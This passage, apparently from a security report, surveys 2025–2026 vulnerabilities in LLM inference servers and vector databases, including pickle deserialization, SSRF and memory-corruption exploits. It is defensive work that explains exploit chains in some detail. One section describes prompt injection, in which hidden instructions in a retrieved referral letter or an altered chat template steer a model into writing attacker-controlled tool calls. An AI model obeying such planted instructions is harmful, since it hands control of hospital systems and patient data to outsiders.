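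Programmers have long known about this weakness of assert. Bandit, a tool that checks Python code for security mistakes, warns about every assert. It issued 74,298 such warnings, 78% of its total, in the Hugging Face repositories that Siddiq and colleagues examined. Most of those asserts were probably harmless, because programmers normally use assert to catch their own mistakes. With so many warnings, a reviewer could easily overlook an assert that guards against an attacker.

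The three trust_remote_code flaws arose because several parts of vLLM could load outside code, and each had to apply the setting correctly. The developers fixed the parts that people reported, but others remained. Routing every import of outside code through one function that checks the setting would be a more lasting fix, because a developer adding a new model could not forget the check. vLLM 0.22.0 is the earliest version that fixes all four flaws, and it also fixes the faulty key check described earlier.

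### GGUF files and chat templates

The inference servers llama.cpp and Ollama use GGUF, a format that packs weights, configuration and chat template into one file. A GGUF file contains no Python, and the format has no instruction for calling functions. But llama.cpp is written in C and C++, which let a program write past the end of the memory it has reserved. Its parser calculates how much memory to reserve from sizes given in the file, and an attacker can choose those sizes.

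On a 64-bit machine, a program usually stores a data size as a whole number below 2⁶⁴. If a calculation gives 2⁶⁴ or more, the computer keeps only the remainder after division by 2⁶⁴, which is called an integer overflow. A file that declares 2⁶⁴ bytes (about 18 exabytes) plus 4 MB of data would appear to need only 4 MB. The program then reserves too little memory and writes beyond it, which may crash the server or, if the attacker controls what the program writes, let the attacker run code.

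In CVE-2026-27940, an overflow of this kind made llama.cpp reserve too little memory while reading a GGUF file. The program then wrote at least 528 bytes of the attacker's data past the end of that memory, according to Tenable's *CVE-2026-27940* (2026). The developers had fixed a similar error in the same source file in July 2025, recorded in OSV's *CVE-2025-53630* (2025), but missed some of the calculations. Build b8146 contains the later fix.

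Operators should not rely on that build alone. Openwall's *Security Advisory* (2026), posted two months later, describes further flaws in llama.cpp's GGUF parsers, including a missing upper limit on a value that controls how data is aligned in the file.

Chat templates are dangerous because developers write them in Jinja, a templating language that can reach the properties of Python objects. A malicious template may use these properties to reach functions that run commands, unless the program applies it in a sandbox, which blocks such access. Versions 0.2.30 to 0.2.71 of llama-cpp-python, which lets Python applications use llama.cpp, applied chat templates without a sandbox (CVE-2024-34359). They took the template from the GGUF file and applied it whenever a user sent a chat message, so an attacker's code would run at the first message. Version 0.2.72 added a sandbox. Even in a sandbox, a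 template determines the text the model receives, so someone who alters it can add hidden instructions to every doctor's question without running any code on the server.

### Remedies and their limits

The hospital group can require safetensors with little effort. By default, vLLM looks for safetensors files and falls back to pickle if it finds none, but an operator can make it accept only safetensors. If a model exists only as pickle, someone has to convert it. This means loading the file, so it should be done on an isolated machine with no patient data. But the format protects only the weight file. All four vLLM flaws would have worked even if the model's weights were in safetensors.

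With trust_remote_code off, some new models won't load until the developers of vLLM or transformers add built-in support for them. If a hospital cannot wait, its staff can read the custom Python before turning the setting on. Their review is useful only if the server later runs the same files they read.

An operator can pin a revision by specifying a commit, an exact recorded state of the repository. The server then fetches that state even if someone has since changed the files. A pin would protect the hospital from an attacker who took over the publisher's account after the pinned commit, but not from malicious code already in that commit. It also does not cover a second repository that supplies the model's code, for which vLLM has a separate revision setting. Custom code can also fetch more files itself. Bandit's checks for unsafe downloads flagged 3,803 places in the Hugging Face repositories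 where code downloaded files from the hub.

A pin does not protect the copy on the hospital's disk either. Siddiq and colleagues describe an attacker who replaces files in the local cache, so the server loads the replacements even though the original repository is clean. Model signing can reveal such changes. The signer computes a hash, a short fingerprint, of each file and signs the list of hashes with a private key. Before the server starts, a program recomputes the hashes and checks the signature with the matching public key. The check fails if any file has changed. The Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, released version 1.0 of a model-signing tool in April 2025.

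A valid signature identifies the key that signed the files and confirms that they have not changed since. A malicious publisher can sign a malicious model, so a signature does not show that the files are harmless. If a publisher does not sign its models, the hospital can review a copy, sign it and keep the private key away from the inference server. It could do the same for its own adapter. The signature check must cover the configuration, custom code and chat template as well as the weights, and the server must load the files from a folder that other users cannot alter after the check.

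## Handling requests: endpoints, media decoders and parsers

Once the server has loaded the model, an attacker can try to exploit it with a request instead of a model file. The server checks the sender's key, fetches any images or videos the request links to and decodes them. It then schedules the request alongside others, generates an answer and parses the answer before returning it.

### The key check

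According to vLLM's security documentation from October 2026, a standard installation requires no API key, and the optional key protects only URL paths that begin with /v1, /v2, /inference or /cohere. An older version of the documentation lists only /v1, so the developers have extended the check, but it still does not apply to every path by default.

The server requires the key for /v1/score but not for /score. Callers without a key can also use the model through /invocations, which exists for compatibility with Amazon's SageMaker platform. Other open addresses let callers pause the server, cancel other people's requests or update the model's weights. An optional development mode lets callers run the engine's internal methods, and an optional separate gRPC port, meant for other programs, has no login. Both are off by default.

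vLLM's developers document the gap, so an operator who looks only for CVE numbers may miss it. Bug hunters have reported parts of it through huntr, which pays for such reports. In March 2026 the site marked two reports about an open scaling endpoint as duplicates and one about the development mode as not applicable. Red Hat's *Configuring API key authentication* describes API keys as basic protection, not a comprehensive solution.

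The hospital's reverse proxy can block the open addresses only if a firewall stops other machines from connecting to vLLM directly. Even then, the web front end attaches its own key to every question, whichever doctor sent it, so a malicious file from any chat account arrives with a valid key.

### Fetching linked images

A request to a model that accepts images may contain an image's web address instead of the image itself, and the server then downloads the image. If the server will fetch any address, a user can make it send requests to machines that the user could not reach directly, an attack called server-side request forgery.

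The image loader in LMDeploy, an inference server developed at Shanghai AI Laboratory, did not check whether an address was internal, according to the maintainers' advisory quoted in The Hacker News (2026). The flaw, CVE-2026-33626, has a severity score of 7.5. Version 0.12.3 added the check.

The security company Sysdig ran a vulnerable copy of LMDeploy as a decoy. Sysdig's *CVE-2026-33626* (2026) reports the first attack 12 hours and 31 minutes after the advisory appeared on GitHub's main advisory page. Sysdig counts from that point because advisories on a project's own page are hard to search. LMDeploy's own page had carried the advisory since 18 April, about three and a half days before the attack. Monthly updates would have been too slow by either count.

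The attacker sent ten requests in eight minutes. In the first, the attacker tried to make LMDeploy fetch temporary credentials from an internal address in Amazon's cloud. In others, the attacker checked for Redis and MySQL databases on the server itself and tested whether the server could connect to outside systems. The attacker also tried an administrative command that can cut the link between machines in an LMDeploy cluster. In the affected versions, this command needed no login by default.

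This incident involved one attacker and one decoy. It is good evidence of speed and intent, but Sysdig reports no real victims. The Hacker News's description of active exploitation could suggest otherwise. Sysdig also suggests that language models help attackers turn detailed advisories into working attacks. This is plausible, since no exploit code was public at the time, but nothing in the session showed how the attacker prepared.

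On a hospital's own machines, a request for cloud credentials would usually fail. The internal network is a better target, because a vector database or monitoring page may accept requests from the inference server without a login. An image loader cannot decode text, so the attacker might learn only that a service exists, but that would still help in planning a larger attack.

vLLM lets an operator list the domains from which it may fetch media. The operator should also turn off redirects, which could lead from a permitted site to an internal address. But the list protects only the code that consults it. Corgea's list of vLLM advisories includes CVE-2026-73560, in which the image and audio loaders for one model family bypassed the usual protections and could also read local files. If the hospital's front end sends uploaded pictures inside the request, the server has no need to fetch links,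 and egress rules can block it from trying.

### CVE-2026-22778: from a video to control of the server

In February 2026 vLLM's developers disclosed a flaw that let an attacker run commands on a server by sending it a link to a malicious video. The attack first revealed where the program's data lay in memory, then overwrote part of that memory.

Operating systems normally place a program's code and data at random addresses, a defence called address space layout randomisation (ASLR). An attacker who can overwrite memory still has to know where useful code lies, and a wrong guess will probably crash the program. When a user sent vLLM an invalid image, the Pillow library produced an error message saying that it could not identify the file. The message included Python's description of the object that held the image, along with the object's memory address. vLLM returned this message to the user,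 revealing most of what an attacker would need to locate the code.

According to NVD, the message reduced the possibilities from 4 billion to about eight. Four billion is roughly 2³² and eight is 2³, so this removed 29 of the 32 bits of uncertainty. If each wrong guess crashed the server and a restart took one minute, eight guesses would take eight minutes, compared with about 8,000 years for 4 billion.

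The second step used a flaw in a video decoder. vLLM decodes videos with OpenCV, an image-processing library whose Python package includes a copy of the video software FFmpeg. OX Security's *Millions of AI Servers at Risk* explains that a video can consist of pictures in the JPEG2000 format, which stores brightness and colour separately. Colour often has a lower resolution, so it gets a smaller area of memory. A field in the file determines which data goes into which area, and the decoder followed it without checking sizes. An attacker could therefore direct the brightness data into the smaller area reserved for colour.

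Suppose a frame measures 1,920 by 1,080 pixels, with one byte per value, and stores colour at half the width and half the height. The brightness data takes up 2,073,600 bytes, but the area for one colour channel holds only 518,400, so the remaining 1.6 million bytes spill into neighbouring memory on the heap, the region where a running program keeps most of its data. By choosing the picture's size and contents, an attacker could replace the address of a function the program was about to call with the address of one that runs operating-system commands.

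OX Security attributes the flaw to FFmpeg 5.1, while GitLab's *CVE-2026-54236* (2026), an advisory on a later flaw, names libopenjp2, a separate JPEG2000 library. vLLM's developers fixed the problem by moving to a newer OpenCV package. A scan of declared packages would have listed OpenCV but probably not the decoder inside it, just as it misses FreeType inside Pillow.

GitLab's *CVE-2026-22778* (2026) gives a severity score of 9.8 and lists the affected versions as 0.8.3 up to, but not including, 0.14.1. Only servers running a video model were exposed, and an API key would not have protected them because the attacker could use /invocations. OX Security's headline about millions of servers seems to rest on vLLM's 3 million monthly downloads, but one server can account for many downloads, and many servers run models that accept only text. The hospital group's 70-billion-parameter text model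 would not have been exposed, but a department using vLLM to analyse endoscopy videos would have been.

Some organisations run vLLM inside another product, and NVD's record also lists versions of Red Hat AI Inference Server, OpenShift AI and Enterprise Linux AI as affected. Red Hat was still adding updates to the record on 29 June 2026, almost five months after vLLM's fix.

The fix for the first step was incomplete. vLLM's developers wrote a function that removes memory addresses from error messages and applied it at four places in the code for the OpenAI-compatible interface. Other code, including the Anthropic-compatible interface, still returned the messages unchanged. OSV's *CVE-2026-54236* (2026) lists versions before 0.23.1rc0 as affected, so version 0.22.0, which fixes the earlier model-loading flaws, still leaks addresses. The severity score is only 5.3 because an attacker can't exploit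 a leaked address without another flaw that corrupts memory.

Later flaws also involved media. Corgea's list includes CVE-2026-115915, in which an EPS image could lead to code execution through Ghostscript. An EPS file contains a PostScript program, which Ghostscript runs to draw the image. Corgea gives the flaw scores of both 8.1 and 9.8. A hospital that needs only JPEG and PNG images can reject all other formats before they reach vLLM.

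A request could also include settings for the media processor. In CVE-2026-114053, one of these settings specified the revision of a model's custom code, which could lead to remote code execution. vLLM now rejects such settings by default, and its documentation advises operators to allow them only if they trust every client.

### Tensors from a stranger

Some applications compute a prompt's embeddings themselves and send them to vLLM in place of text, as a tensor (PyTorch's term for an array of numbers). Vulners' *vLLM deserialization vulnerability leading to DoS and potential RCE* describes CVE-2025-62164, a flaw in how vLLM loaded these tensors. A malicious tensor could corrupt the server's memory, which would crash it and might let the attacker run code. Any user with access to the interface could exploit the flaw, according to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2018*, which lists versions 0.10.2 and 0.11.0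 as affected and 0.11.1 as fixed. Corgea lists the flaw's severity score as 8.8.

Sparse tensors show why such input is dangerous. A sparse tensor stores only the nonzero entries, their positions and the shape of the full array. If a program does not check the positions, an entry outside the declared shape can overwrite unrelated memory. The shape can also be harmful, because a file of a few hundred bytes could declare an array of 300,000 by 300,000 four-byte numbers, which would take up 360 GB when expanded. vLLM now calculates the expanded size first and by default rejects anything above 2 GiB.

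The first repair was incomplete. NVD's *CVE-2026-56340* (2026), a follow-up record, covers versions before 0.13.0. NVD's staff rated only its effect on availability, so they did not assume that an attacker could run code. Corgea also lists CVE-2026-73557, in which an attacker could bypass the repair by sending several prompt parts that the server processed at the same time. A hospital whose front end sends only text does not need this kind of input and can refuse it altogether.

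### Requests that stop the server

An inference server handles many users' requests in one engine, so a single faulty request can interrupt them all. In CVE-2026-54234, the fault arose during speculative decoding, in which the server quickly drafts several tokens and the main model then accepts or rejects them. A crafted series of requests could make this step produce a token ID outside the model's vocabulary, which crashed the engine. No client could get an answer until the engine restarted.

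Red Hat's *CVE-2026-54234* rates the flaw at 7.5, based only on lost availability. The attack used the gRPC port, so operators who had never opened that port were not exposed. Red Hat advises others to limit the port to trusted clients.

Some requests exhaust a server without a programming error of this kind. A client can ask for several independent answers to one prompt. vLLM allows up to 16,384 by default, though its documentation suggests a limit of 64 or 128 for a public service. A client can also supply a regular expression, which describes the format the answer must follow, and some expressions take extremely long to prepare. Corgea's list includes a flaw in which two of vLLM's format libraries had no time limit for this preparation (CVE-2026-55574), and a later entry for the same flaw in a third library, which the developers had missed (CVE-2026-73556).

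### GRIEF: faults that need several requests

Some faults appear only when valid requests overlap in a particular way. *Continuous Discovery of Vulnerabilities in LLM Serving Systems with Fuzzing* (Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a search for these faults using GRIEF, a fuzzer, which is a tool that repeatedly alters a program's input and watches for failures. Most fuzzers alter a file or a single request, but GRIEF alters a timetable of when clients send, cancel or abandon their requests. It shifts the times, adds or removes events, and joins parts of different timetables. It also monitors delays and the server's cache to help choose what to try next.

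Wrong answers are harder to detect than crashes, because a model may answer the same question differently for harmless reasons. GRIEF therefore replays a suspicious timetable with random choices turned off and finds the first position p at which the new answer differs from the old one. It then calculates

Δ = Lₚ(new token) − Lₚ(old token),

where Lₚ is the logarithm of the probability that the model gives a token during the replay. If the old token is still among the likeliest candidates and Δ is small, GRIEF dismisses the difference as a near-tie. For example, probabilities of 0.41 and 0.39 give a Δ of about 0.05. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.001 give 6.8, which suggests that something in the server disturbed the original answer.

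The researchers ran GRIEF for eight hours on each of two engines, vLLM and SGLang, with a model of half a billion parameters. They report 15 potential vulnerabilities, ten of them confirmed by the engines' developers and two with CVE numbers. Their breakdown by type adds up to only 13:

| Type of failure | vLLM | SGLang | Confirmed, both engines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrupted state or poor separation of requests | 5 | 2 | 7 |
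| Severe slowdown | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Crash or hang | 1 | 1 | 1 |

For a hospital, the corrupted answers are the most worrying result. Zhao and colleagues gave an 8-billion-parameter model school mathematics problems alone, then alongside a normal request, and then alongside a request that triggered a fault in vLLM's key-value cache. In one problem, the correct sum was 24 + 48 + 15 = 87. The model answered 87 in all ten trials when the problem was sent alone, but 63 in all ten during the attack, because it left out the 24. The wrong answer was fluent and the server reported no error, so a doctor who asked for a total dose might have no reason to doubt a similar mistake.

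In a further test, the researchers replaced the triggering prompt with two unrelated ones, and each affected answer stayed exactly the same. This casts doubt on the paper's description of one symptom as a wrong value copied from another request. The attacker could therefore spoil an answer but not choose its content, and the test gives no sign that one user's text reached another. This fault became CVE-2026-7141, which Corgea lists with a score of 5.6.

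In the slowdown test, eight clients used a vLLM server normally, with a median time to first token of 12.1 milliseconds. A ninth client then repeatedly sent one kind of valid request, one at a time. Over the next 47 minutes, only 16 of the other clients' requests received a first token, compared with 3,618 in the period before the attack. The server did not crash, and it recovered when the ninth client stopped. The attacking requests created extra work for the loop that drives every user's request, and the operating system kept interrupting that loop.

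SGLang crashed when requests for the base model and two adapters arrived close together while the cache was nearly full. GRIEF found the crash in about two minutes, and a replay crashed a fresh server in about ten seconds. The fictional hospital group has only one adapter, so this combination could not occur there until it added a second.

Zhao and colleagues tested vLLM 0.18.0 and 0.19.0 and SGLang 0.5.10.post1, and they note that their tool may need changes to work with other engines or multi-machine systems. They give examples of corrupted answers but no overall rate, and they withhold the exact triggers to protect unpatched servers, so operators cannot tell from the paper how often ordinary traffic would cause the same faults. Their scenario also assumes that the attacker directly controls the timing and settings of requests, while someone using a hospital's chat page would have less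 control over both.

### Generated text as untrusted input

The server often parses the model's output before returning it. For example, it may separate the model's reasoning from the final reply, or turn part of the text into a tool call, which is a structured request for another program to do something. An outsider may have written part of the prompt and can therefore influence this output, but a programmer might still trust it because it comes from the organisation's own model.

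A referral letter from outside the hospital could contain hidden instructions, and the search system could retrieve it when a doctor asks a harmless question. The model may follow the instructions and write a tool call containing the attacker's text. If the parser evaluates that text as Python code, or a tool inserts it into an operating-system command, as in some of the advisories that Shifat and colleagues classified, the attacker can take control of the machine. The key check and the reverse proxy would not prevent this, because the request came from a legitimate user.

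It is safer to treat generated text like a file uploaded by a stranger. The parser should accept only a fixed data format, limit the size of the text and the time spent parsing it, and never run any of it as code. The program that receives a tool call also has to check whether the user is allowed to request that action.

vLLM can connect a model to a Python tool that runs the model's code inside a container. The tool is off by default, and vLLM's documentation warns that the container has no network isolation unless the operator adds it. Without that isolation, code that a malicious document induced the model to write could reach other services on the hospital's network, including PyTorch's internal connections, which require no login. The documentation recommends that operators consider building a stricter sandbox for production use.

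## Messages between workers and shared caches

A server that runs a large model exchanges messages with its own processes and often with neighbouring machines, usually through ports that no user needs. Many of these ports require no login, and in several popular inference servers an attacker could run their own code by sending a single message to one of them.

### Why servers split a model, and what they share

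The hospital group's 140 GB of weights will not fit on a GPU with 80 GB of memory, so the server has to divide them between at least two. *Fast Engine Recovery* (2026), by LMSYS, which develops SGLang, describes a trillion-parameter model on eight GPUs, with about 120 GB on each. Reading the weights from disk took 495 seconds. Without LMSYS's proposed faster restart method, one crash could therefore stop such a service for more than eight minutes.

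Typically one worker process controls each GPU. Each worker calculates part of every layer, and the workers combine their results over a fast channel made for GPUs. A scheduler sends them token IDs, settings and instructions about which request to process next in separate messages. Some sites use one group of machines to read prompts and another to write answers, which is called disaggregated serving. The first group must then send its key-value cache to the second.

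The cache stores intermediate results of attention, the step in which a model relates each token to the ones before it. In each layer, the model compares a query vector q for the current token with a key vector kᵢ for every token so far. The results determine how much each token's value vector vᵢ contributes:

output = Σᵢ wᵢvᵢ, where wᵢ = exp(q·kᵢ/√d) / Σⱼ exp(q·kⱼ/√d)

and d is the length of a key. The keys and values of earlier tokens do not change as the answer grows, so the server can keep them. For a patient file of 10,000 tokens and an answer of 500, a server without a cache would process about 5.1 million token positions, compared with about 10,500 with one.

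The cache is large. Suppose a 70-billion-parameter model has 80 layers, and each layer stores eight keys and eight values per token, each 128 numbers long. At two bytes per number, the cache takes up about 0.33 MB per token, or 3.3 GB for the patient file. LMCache, an open-source program, moves caches out of GPU memory and lets several servers share them, so that they don't have to process the same long document twice.

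A stolen cache can reveal the text it was computed from. In the first layer of most models, a token's key depends only on the token and its position. An attacker with the same open weights could calculate the key for every token in the vocabulary and look for matches in the cache.

A shared cache must also return the right entry. GitLab's *CVE-2026-10813* (2026) describes a flaw in LMCache up to version 0.4.6, which identified images by a 16-bit hash with 65,536 possible values. If the hashes are evenly spread, there is a 50% chance that two images in a set of about 300 share a value. The server might then answer a question about one image with cached data from another, if the rest of the prompt matched. GitLab says a deliberate attack would be difficult and require local access.

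### Pickle behind an open socket

Many inference servers use the ZeroMQ library to send coordinating messages. A program opens a socket, an endpoint for network messages, and binds it to an address. A socket bound to localhost accepts connections only from programs on the same machine, while one bound to all interfaces accepts them from any machine that can reach the port. ZeroMQ does not require a login unless the developer adds one.

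ZeroMQ's Python library includes a function, recv_pyobj, that receives bytes and passes them to pickle. Developers who use it don't have to design a message format, because pickle can rebuild almost any Python object. But, as with a malicious model file, whoever sends the message can run code on the receiving machine. Some programs check the object's type, but only after pickle has rebuilt it, when the attacker's code has already run.

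An attacker who uses a model file must get someone to load it, but one who can reach an open socket needs no help. vLLM's API key and the hospital's reverse proxy protect the web interface but not a ZeroMQ socket, which listens on a different port.

### ShadowMQ and its repairs

Oligo Security, which sells software that detects attacks on running programs, described this pattern in November 2025 and named it ShadowMQ. Its researchers first noticed it in Meta's Llama Stack in 2024. They then found nearly identical code in vLLM, NVIDIA's TensorRT-LLM, SGLang and Modular's Max Server.

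Oligo attributes the spread to copying, and its evidence is strongest for SGLang, where the vulnerable file began with the words "Adapted from vLLM". Max Server borrowed from both vLLM and SGLang. Oligo's researchers found the flaw first in Llama Stack, but that does not show that vLLM's developers copied it from Meta. Oligo also does not quote a copied file for TensorRT-LLM. Some developers may have made the mistake independently, since recv_pyobj is a shortcut that the library itself provides.

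The projects repaired it in different ways:

| Project | CVE | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Stack | CVE-2024-50050 | JSON instead of pickle, October 2024 |
| vLLM | CVE-2025-30165 | A new engine by default, May 2025 |
| TensorRT-LLM | CVE-2025-23254 | Message authentication, May 2025 |
| Max Server | CVE-2025-60455 | msgpack instead of pickle, June 2025 |

JSON and msgpack, a more compact format, describe plain data such as numbers, text and lists. A program that reads them correctly does not need to call functions named in the message, so these repairs remove the cause of the vulnerability. vLLM's change protected operators who moved to the new engine, but those who deliberately stayed on the old one were still running the vulnerable code.

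NVIDIA's fix restricts who can send a message. The sender uses a secret key to compute a short code from the message, and the receiver checks the code by repeating the calculation before it unpickles anything. A stranger without the key can't produce a valid code, but an intruder who has taken over one worker probably can, because that worker needs the key to send its own messages. The intruder could then use pickle to attack the other workers. The best protection combines authentication with a data-only format, since a stranger's message can do harm even if it can't run code.

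Oligo also found thousands of ZeroMQ sockets open to the public internet. Other kinds of software use ZeroMQ too, and Oligo does not say how many of the sockets belonged to inference servers. When Oligo published its findings, Microsoft's research server Sarathi-Serve had no fix, and SGLang's fix was incomplete.

### The same mistake in 2026

New reports of unsafe pickle messages continued throughout 2026, mostly in optional features for splitting work across machines:

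| Software and flaw | Feature needed | Default address | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGLang, CVE-2026-3059 | Multimodal generation | All interfaces | 0.5.10 |
| SGLang, CVE-2026-3060 | Separate encoder processes | All interfaces | 0.5.10 |
| SGLang, CVE-2026-14890 | Expert-parallel backup | A network address | No patch at disclosure in July |
| KTransformers, CVE-2026-63767 | balance_serve mode | All interfaces | Commit def0f93 |
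| LightLLM, CVE-2026-26220 | Disaggregated serving | Refuses localhost | None at disclosure in February |
| LMDeploy, CVE-2026-76850 | Disaggregated serving | Connects to an address in the request | 0.16.0 |
| LMCache, CVE-2026-105192 | Multiprocess mode | Localhost | 0.5.6 |

Two vulnerability records for KTransformers, which can run parts of a model on ordinary processors, appear to describe the same socket. OffSeq's *CVE-2026-26210* lists versions up to 0.5.3 and the balance_serve mode. OSV's *CVE-2026-63767* (2026) extends the affected range through 0.6.3, but one of its fields gives 0.6.3 as the fixed version. An operator should therefore check for the commit that fixes the flaw rather than rely on the version number.

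LightLLM used WebSockets, a different kind of connection, but also passed the bytes to pickle. *CVE-2026-26220* (CVE Reports, 2026) reports that the program would not start on localhost, so operators could not use the simplest safeguard. OffSeq's *CVE-2026-90919* (September 2026) lists another critical deserialization flaw in LightLLM.

VulnCheck's *LMDeploy Remote Code Execution via Unsafe Pickle Deserialization* explains that a caller could use LMDeploy's web interface to name a machine, and the engine would connect to it and unpickle its messages. Because the engine opened the connection, blocking incoming connections to the ZeroMQ port would not have prevented this. An API key would have blocked strangers from making the request, but LMDeploy sets none by default. A firewall that limited outgoing connections would also have stopped an attacker from directing the engine to a machine on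 the internet.

### SGLang's unfinished repair

Orca Security found more than 20 places where SGLang used pickle, and its researcher reported CVE-2026-3059 and CVE-2026-3060 in February 2026. The multimodal feature had a setting for the socket's address, but the code ignored it and listened on every interface, so an operator who had chosen a private address was still exposed. These two flaws did not affect servers that handled only text in SGLang's default configuration.

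CERT/CC, a Carnegie Mellon University centre that coordinates vulnerability disclosure, proposed binding the socket to localhost and reading messages as msgpack, falling back to pickle if that failed. Orca points out that a malicious pickle message would fail to parse as msgpack and then be read as pickle. Binding to localhost would therefore have provided nearly all the protection against attacks from other machines.

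SGLang's developers also adopted a restricted pickle reader, SafeUnpickler. A contributor, zwang86 (2026), found that it added 300 to 500 nanoseconds per message. That more than doubled the time for the smallest message, but an inference server typically takes milliseconds to produce a token, so speed was a poor reason to leave messages unchecked. However, SafeUnpickler relied on a list of forbidden functions, and in July CERT/CC reported that an attacker could get past the list through an address for loading adapters (CVE-2026-15969). Lists of dangerous functions had failed in model scanners for the same reason.

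SGLang 0.5.10 fixed the two flaws that Orca had reported, according to CERT/CC, but others followed. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-536* (2026) describes a socket in the multimodal scheduler that listens on all interfaces by default (CVE-2026-7301). Antiproof's *Three RCEs in SGLang*, written by the flaw's finders, instead lists listening on all interfaces as a condition for the attack. An operator can settle this for a particular server by checking which address the socket uses.

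CVE-2026-14890 is harder to resolve. It affects a backup system for models whose specialised parts, called experts, run on several GPUs. CERT/CC's *SGLang contains a vulnerable pickle deserialization vulnerability through the expert-parallel subsystem* (2026) reported in July that no patch existed. The developers had begun to replace pickle with msgpack, but pickle was still the default.

MITRE's *CVE-2026-14890* (2026) lists versions through 0.5.14 as affected. That may only have been the newest version at the time, so the entry does not show that 0.5.15 was safe. NVD's *CVE-2026-14890* (2026), last changed on 10 August, links to mitigations but not to a patch. Action1's *CVE-2026-14890* announces a patch but does not name a version, so operators cannot act on it.

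SGLang has since reached version 1.0, according to its *Environment Variables*. Updating is sensible, but operators who use expert-parallel backup should treat the flaw as open until the release notes or code show a fix. In the meantime, CERT/CC advises setting SGLANG_USE_PICKLE_IPC to false and keeping the port away from untrusted networks.

### LMCache: a safe default and an unsafe example

LMCache can run inside a single vLLM process, where it opens no network port for sharing its cache. In multiprocess mode, it runs as a separate server, and workers use ZeroMQ to register with it and share cached data. The server listens only on localhost by default. This works for a single inference machine, but if several machines share a cache, the operator has to choose an address that the others can reach.

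The example configuration that LMCache's developers provided for Kubernetes, a widely used system for running containers across machines, made the server listen on every network interface. An operator who copied it unchanged would have opened the port. On the official container images, the process also ran as root, the account with full control of the container.

On 7 October 2026 the security company JFrog disclosed that one message to this port could run code. The Hacker News' *Unpatched Critical LMCache Flaw Lets Unauthenticated Attackers Run Code Remotely* (2026) explains that the server unpickled part of the message while reading its arguments, before it checked the message type. The flaw, CVE-2026-105192, had been present since version 0.3.9, released a year earlier. JFrog's severity score of 9.8 applies to a server on a reachable address, not to one on localhost.

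The messages already used msgpack, which lets developers add their own data types, but LMCache had added one whose contents were passed to pickle. Checking only which format the messages used would have missed the danger.

No fixed version existed at disclosure, so for several days operators could only restrict access to the port or stop using it. By 16 October, LMCache 0.5.6 was available. According to OffSeq's *LMCache* (2026), the new version replaced the pickle type with a fixed list of permitted data types, moved the example configurations to localhost and stopped running the containers as root. It also changed the message format, so operators should update the cache server and its workers together.

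An update does not change a configuration file that an operator has already copied, so a hospital that used the old example would still have a socket listening on every interface. A message could no longer run code through pickle, but the listed changes do not add a login, so a stranger might still be able to interfere with the cache.

Weaker evidence from other reports suggests that this concern is real. The day before JFrog's disclosure, a GitHub user opened six reports about LMCache, including one alleging that anyone could read other users' cached data. The maintainers had not confirmed any of them when The Hacker News covered the reports. A separate flaw in vLLM's link to LMCache (CVE-2026-105756), fixed in vLLM 0.30.0, let one malformed request crash the engine.

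### Open ports without pickle

llama.cpp has an optional RPC server, which lets one machine use the processors and memory of others. It does not use pickle, yet in November 2026 VulnCheck disclosed a flaw that could let anyone who reached its port run code (CVE-2026-137567).

A client can request that this server copy a tensor to a particular place in memory. The server should first check that the destination lies inside the memory reserved for such data, but when the destination tensor had no elements, it skipped the check and still made the copy. ThreatRoundup's *CVE-2026-137567* (2026) reproduces NVD's description, in which the attacker first gets the start address of the reserved memory from the server and then picks a destination below it. Randomizing memory addresses offers little protection if the server discloses them on request. In vLLM's video flaw, the attacker needed a faulty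 error message to learn a memory address.

The flaw affects llama.cpp builds b11450 to b12657, and the developers released the fix, b12658, two days before the disclosure. Only machines running the RPC server were exposed. *Critical llama.cpp Flaw Lets Attackers Run Code on AI Servers* (Faisal, 2026) reports no known attacks and notes that the project's documentation already called the feature "fragile and insecure". The server has no login, and this was its third critical flaw in about five weeks.

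Intruder's *CVE-2026-78147* (2026) explains that an earlier fix to the same component added a check for a missing memory buffer but left other fields in the message unchecked. GitHub automatically closed the report of the remaining problem because nobody had responded to it.

Other internal services have had flaws that don't involve pickle. OffSeq's *CVE-2026-103764* (2026) lists a critical flaw in Mooncake, which moves key-value caches between machines and trusted a memory address from outside. OffSeq's entry for CVE-2026-137657 says that in LMDeploy 0.9.0 through 0.18.0, anyone who could reach an open address in the proxy for disaggregated serving could exhaust its memory. LMDeploy 0.16.0, which fixed the pickle flaw, is therefore still vulnerable to this one.

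An attacker may not need a memory error. SGLang has a function that sends model weights from one group of GPUs to another. According to CERT/CC's July report, on a server without API keys, a stranger could start the transfer and receive all the weights (CVE-2026-15978). If the hospital group had merged its adapter into the model, the stolen copy would include what the adapter had learned from patient letters. The server has to check who is making the request, because the request is valid and a safer message format would not block it.

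## Vector databases and the documents behind them

An inference server handles a few retrieved passages at a time, but the hospital group's vector database stores all 10 million. Between November 2025 and June 2026, researchers disclosed flaws in Milvus and Chroma. Some let a stranger take over the database, and others let anyone with an account read or change another department's data.

### Passages, embeddings and search

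To fill the database, an ingestion program cuts each document into passages of perhaps a few hundred tokens, often overlapping them so that a sentence on the boundary appears whole in at least one. The embedding model computes a vector for every token in a passage and combines these into a single vector, for example by averaging. Developers train these models to give similar vectors to passages with similar meanings, even if they share no words. A search about contrast allergy can therefore return a note that the patient "came out in hives after the iodine injection".

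Each record in the database usually contains an ID, the vector, the text of the passage and metadata such as the patient number, department, date and source file. The metadata can be sensitive even without the text, since a patient number next to the word "psychiatry" suggests that the patient has received psychiatric care.

In a search, the database compares the question's vector with the stored ones. Suppose vectors had only two numbers and the question's was (3, 4). A passage at (4, 3) would have a cosine similarity of 24/25, or 0.96, and one at (−4, 3) would have a cosine similarity of 0, so the database would return the first. With 10 million vectors of 1,024 numbers each, comparing the question with every passage takes about 10 billion multiplications. Many databases avoid this with a graph that links each vector to some of its near neighbours. The search starts at one vector, moves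 to whichever neighbour is closest to the question, and stops when no neighbour is closer than the current vector. It examines a small fraction of the records but sometimes misses a good match.

Databases group records into collections. Chroma also groups collections by tenant, meaning a customer or department whose data should stay separate from everyone else's.

### Three ways past the login

| Flaw | Affected versions | Fixed versions | Severity |
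|---|---|---|---|
| Milvus, CVE-2025-64513 | Before 2.4.24, 2.5.21 or 2.6.5, depending on the series | 2.4.24, 2.5.21, 2.6.5 | 9.3 |
| Milvus, CVE-2026-26190 | Before 2.5.27, and 2.6.0 up to but not including 2.6.10 | 2.5.27, 2.6.10 | 9.8 |
| Chroma, CVE-2026-45829 | Python server, 1.0.0 to 1.5.9 | None listed | 9.3 |

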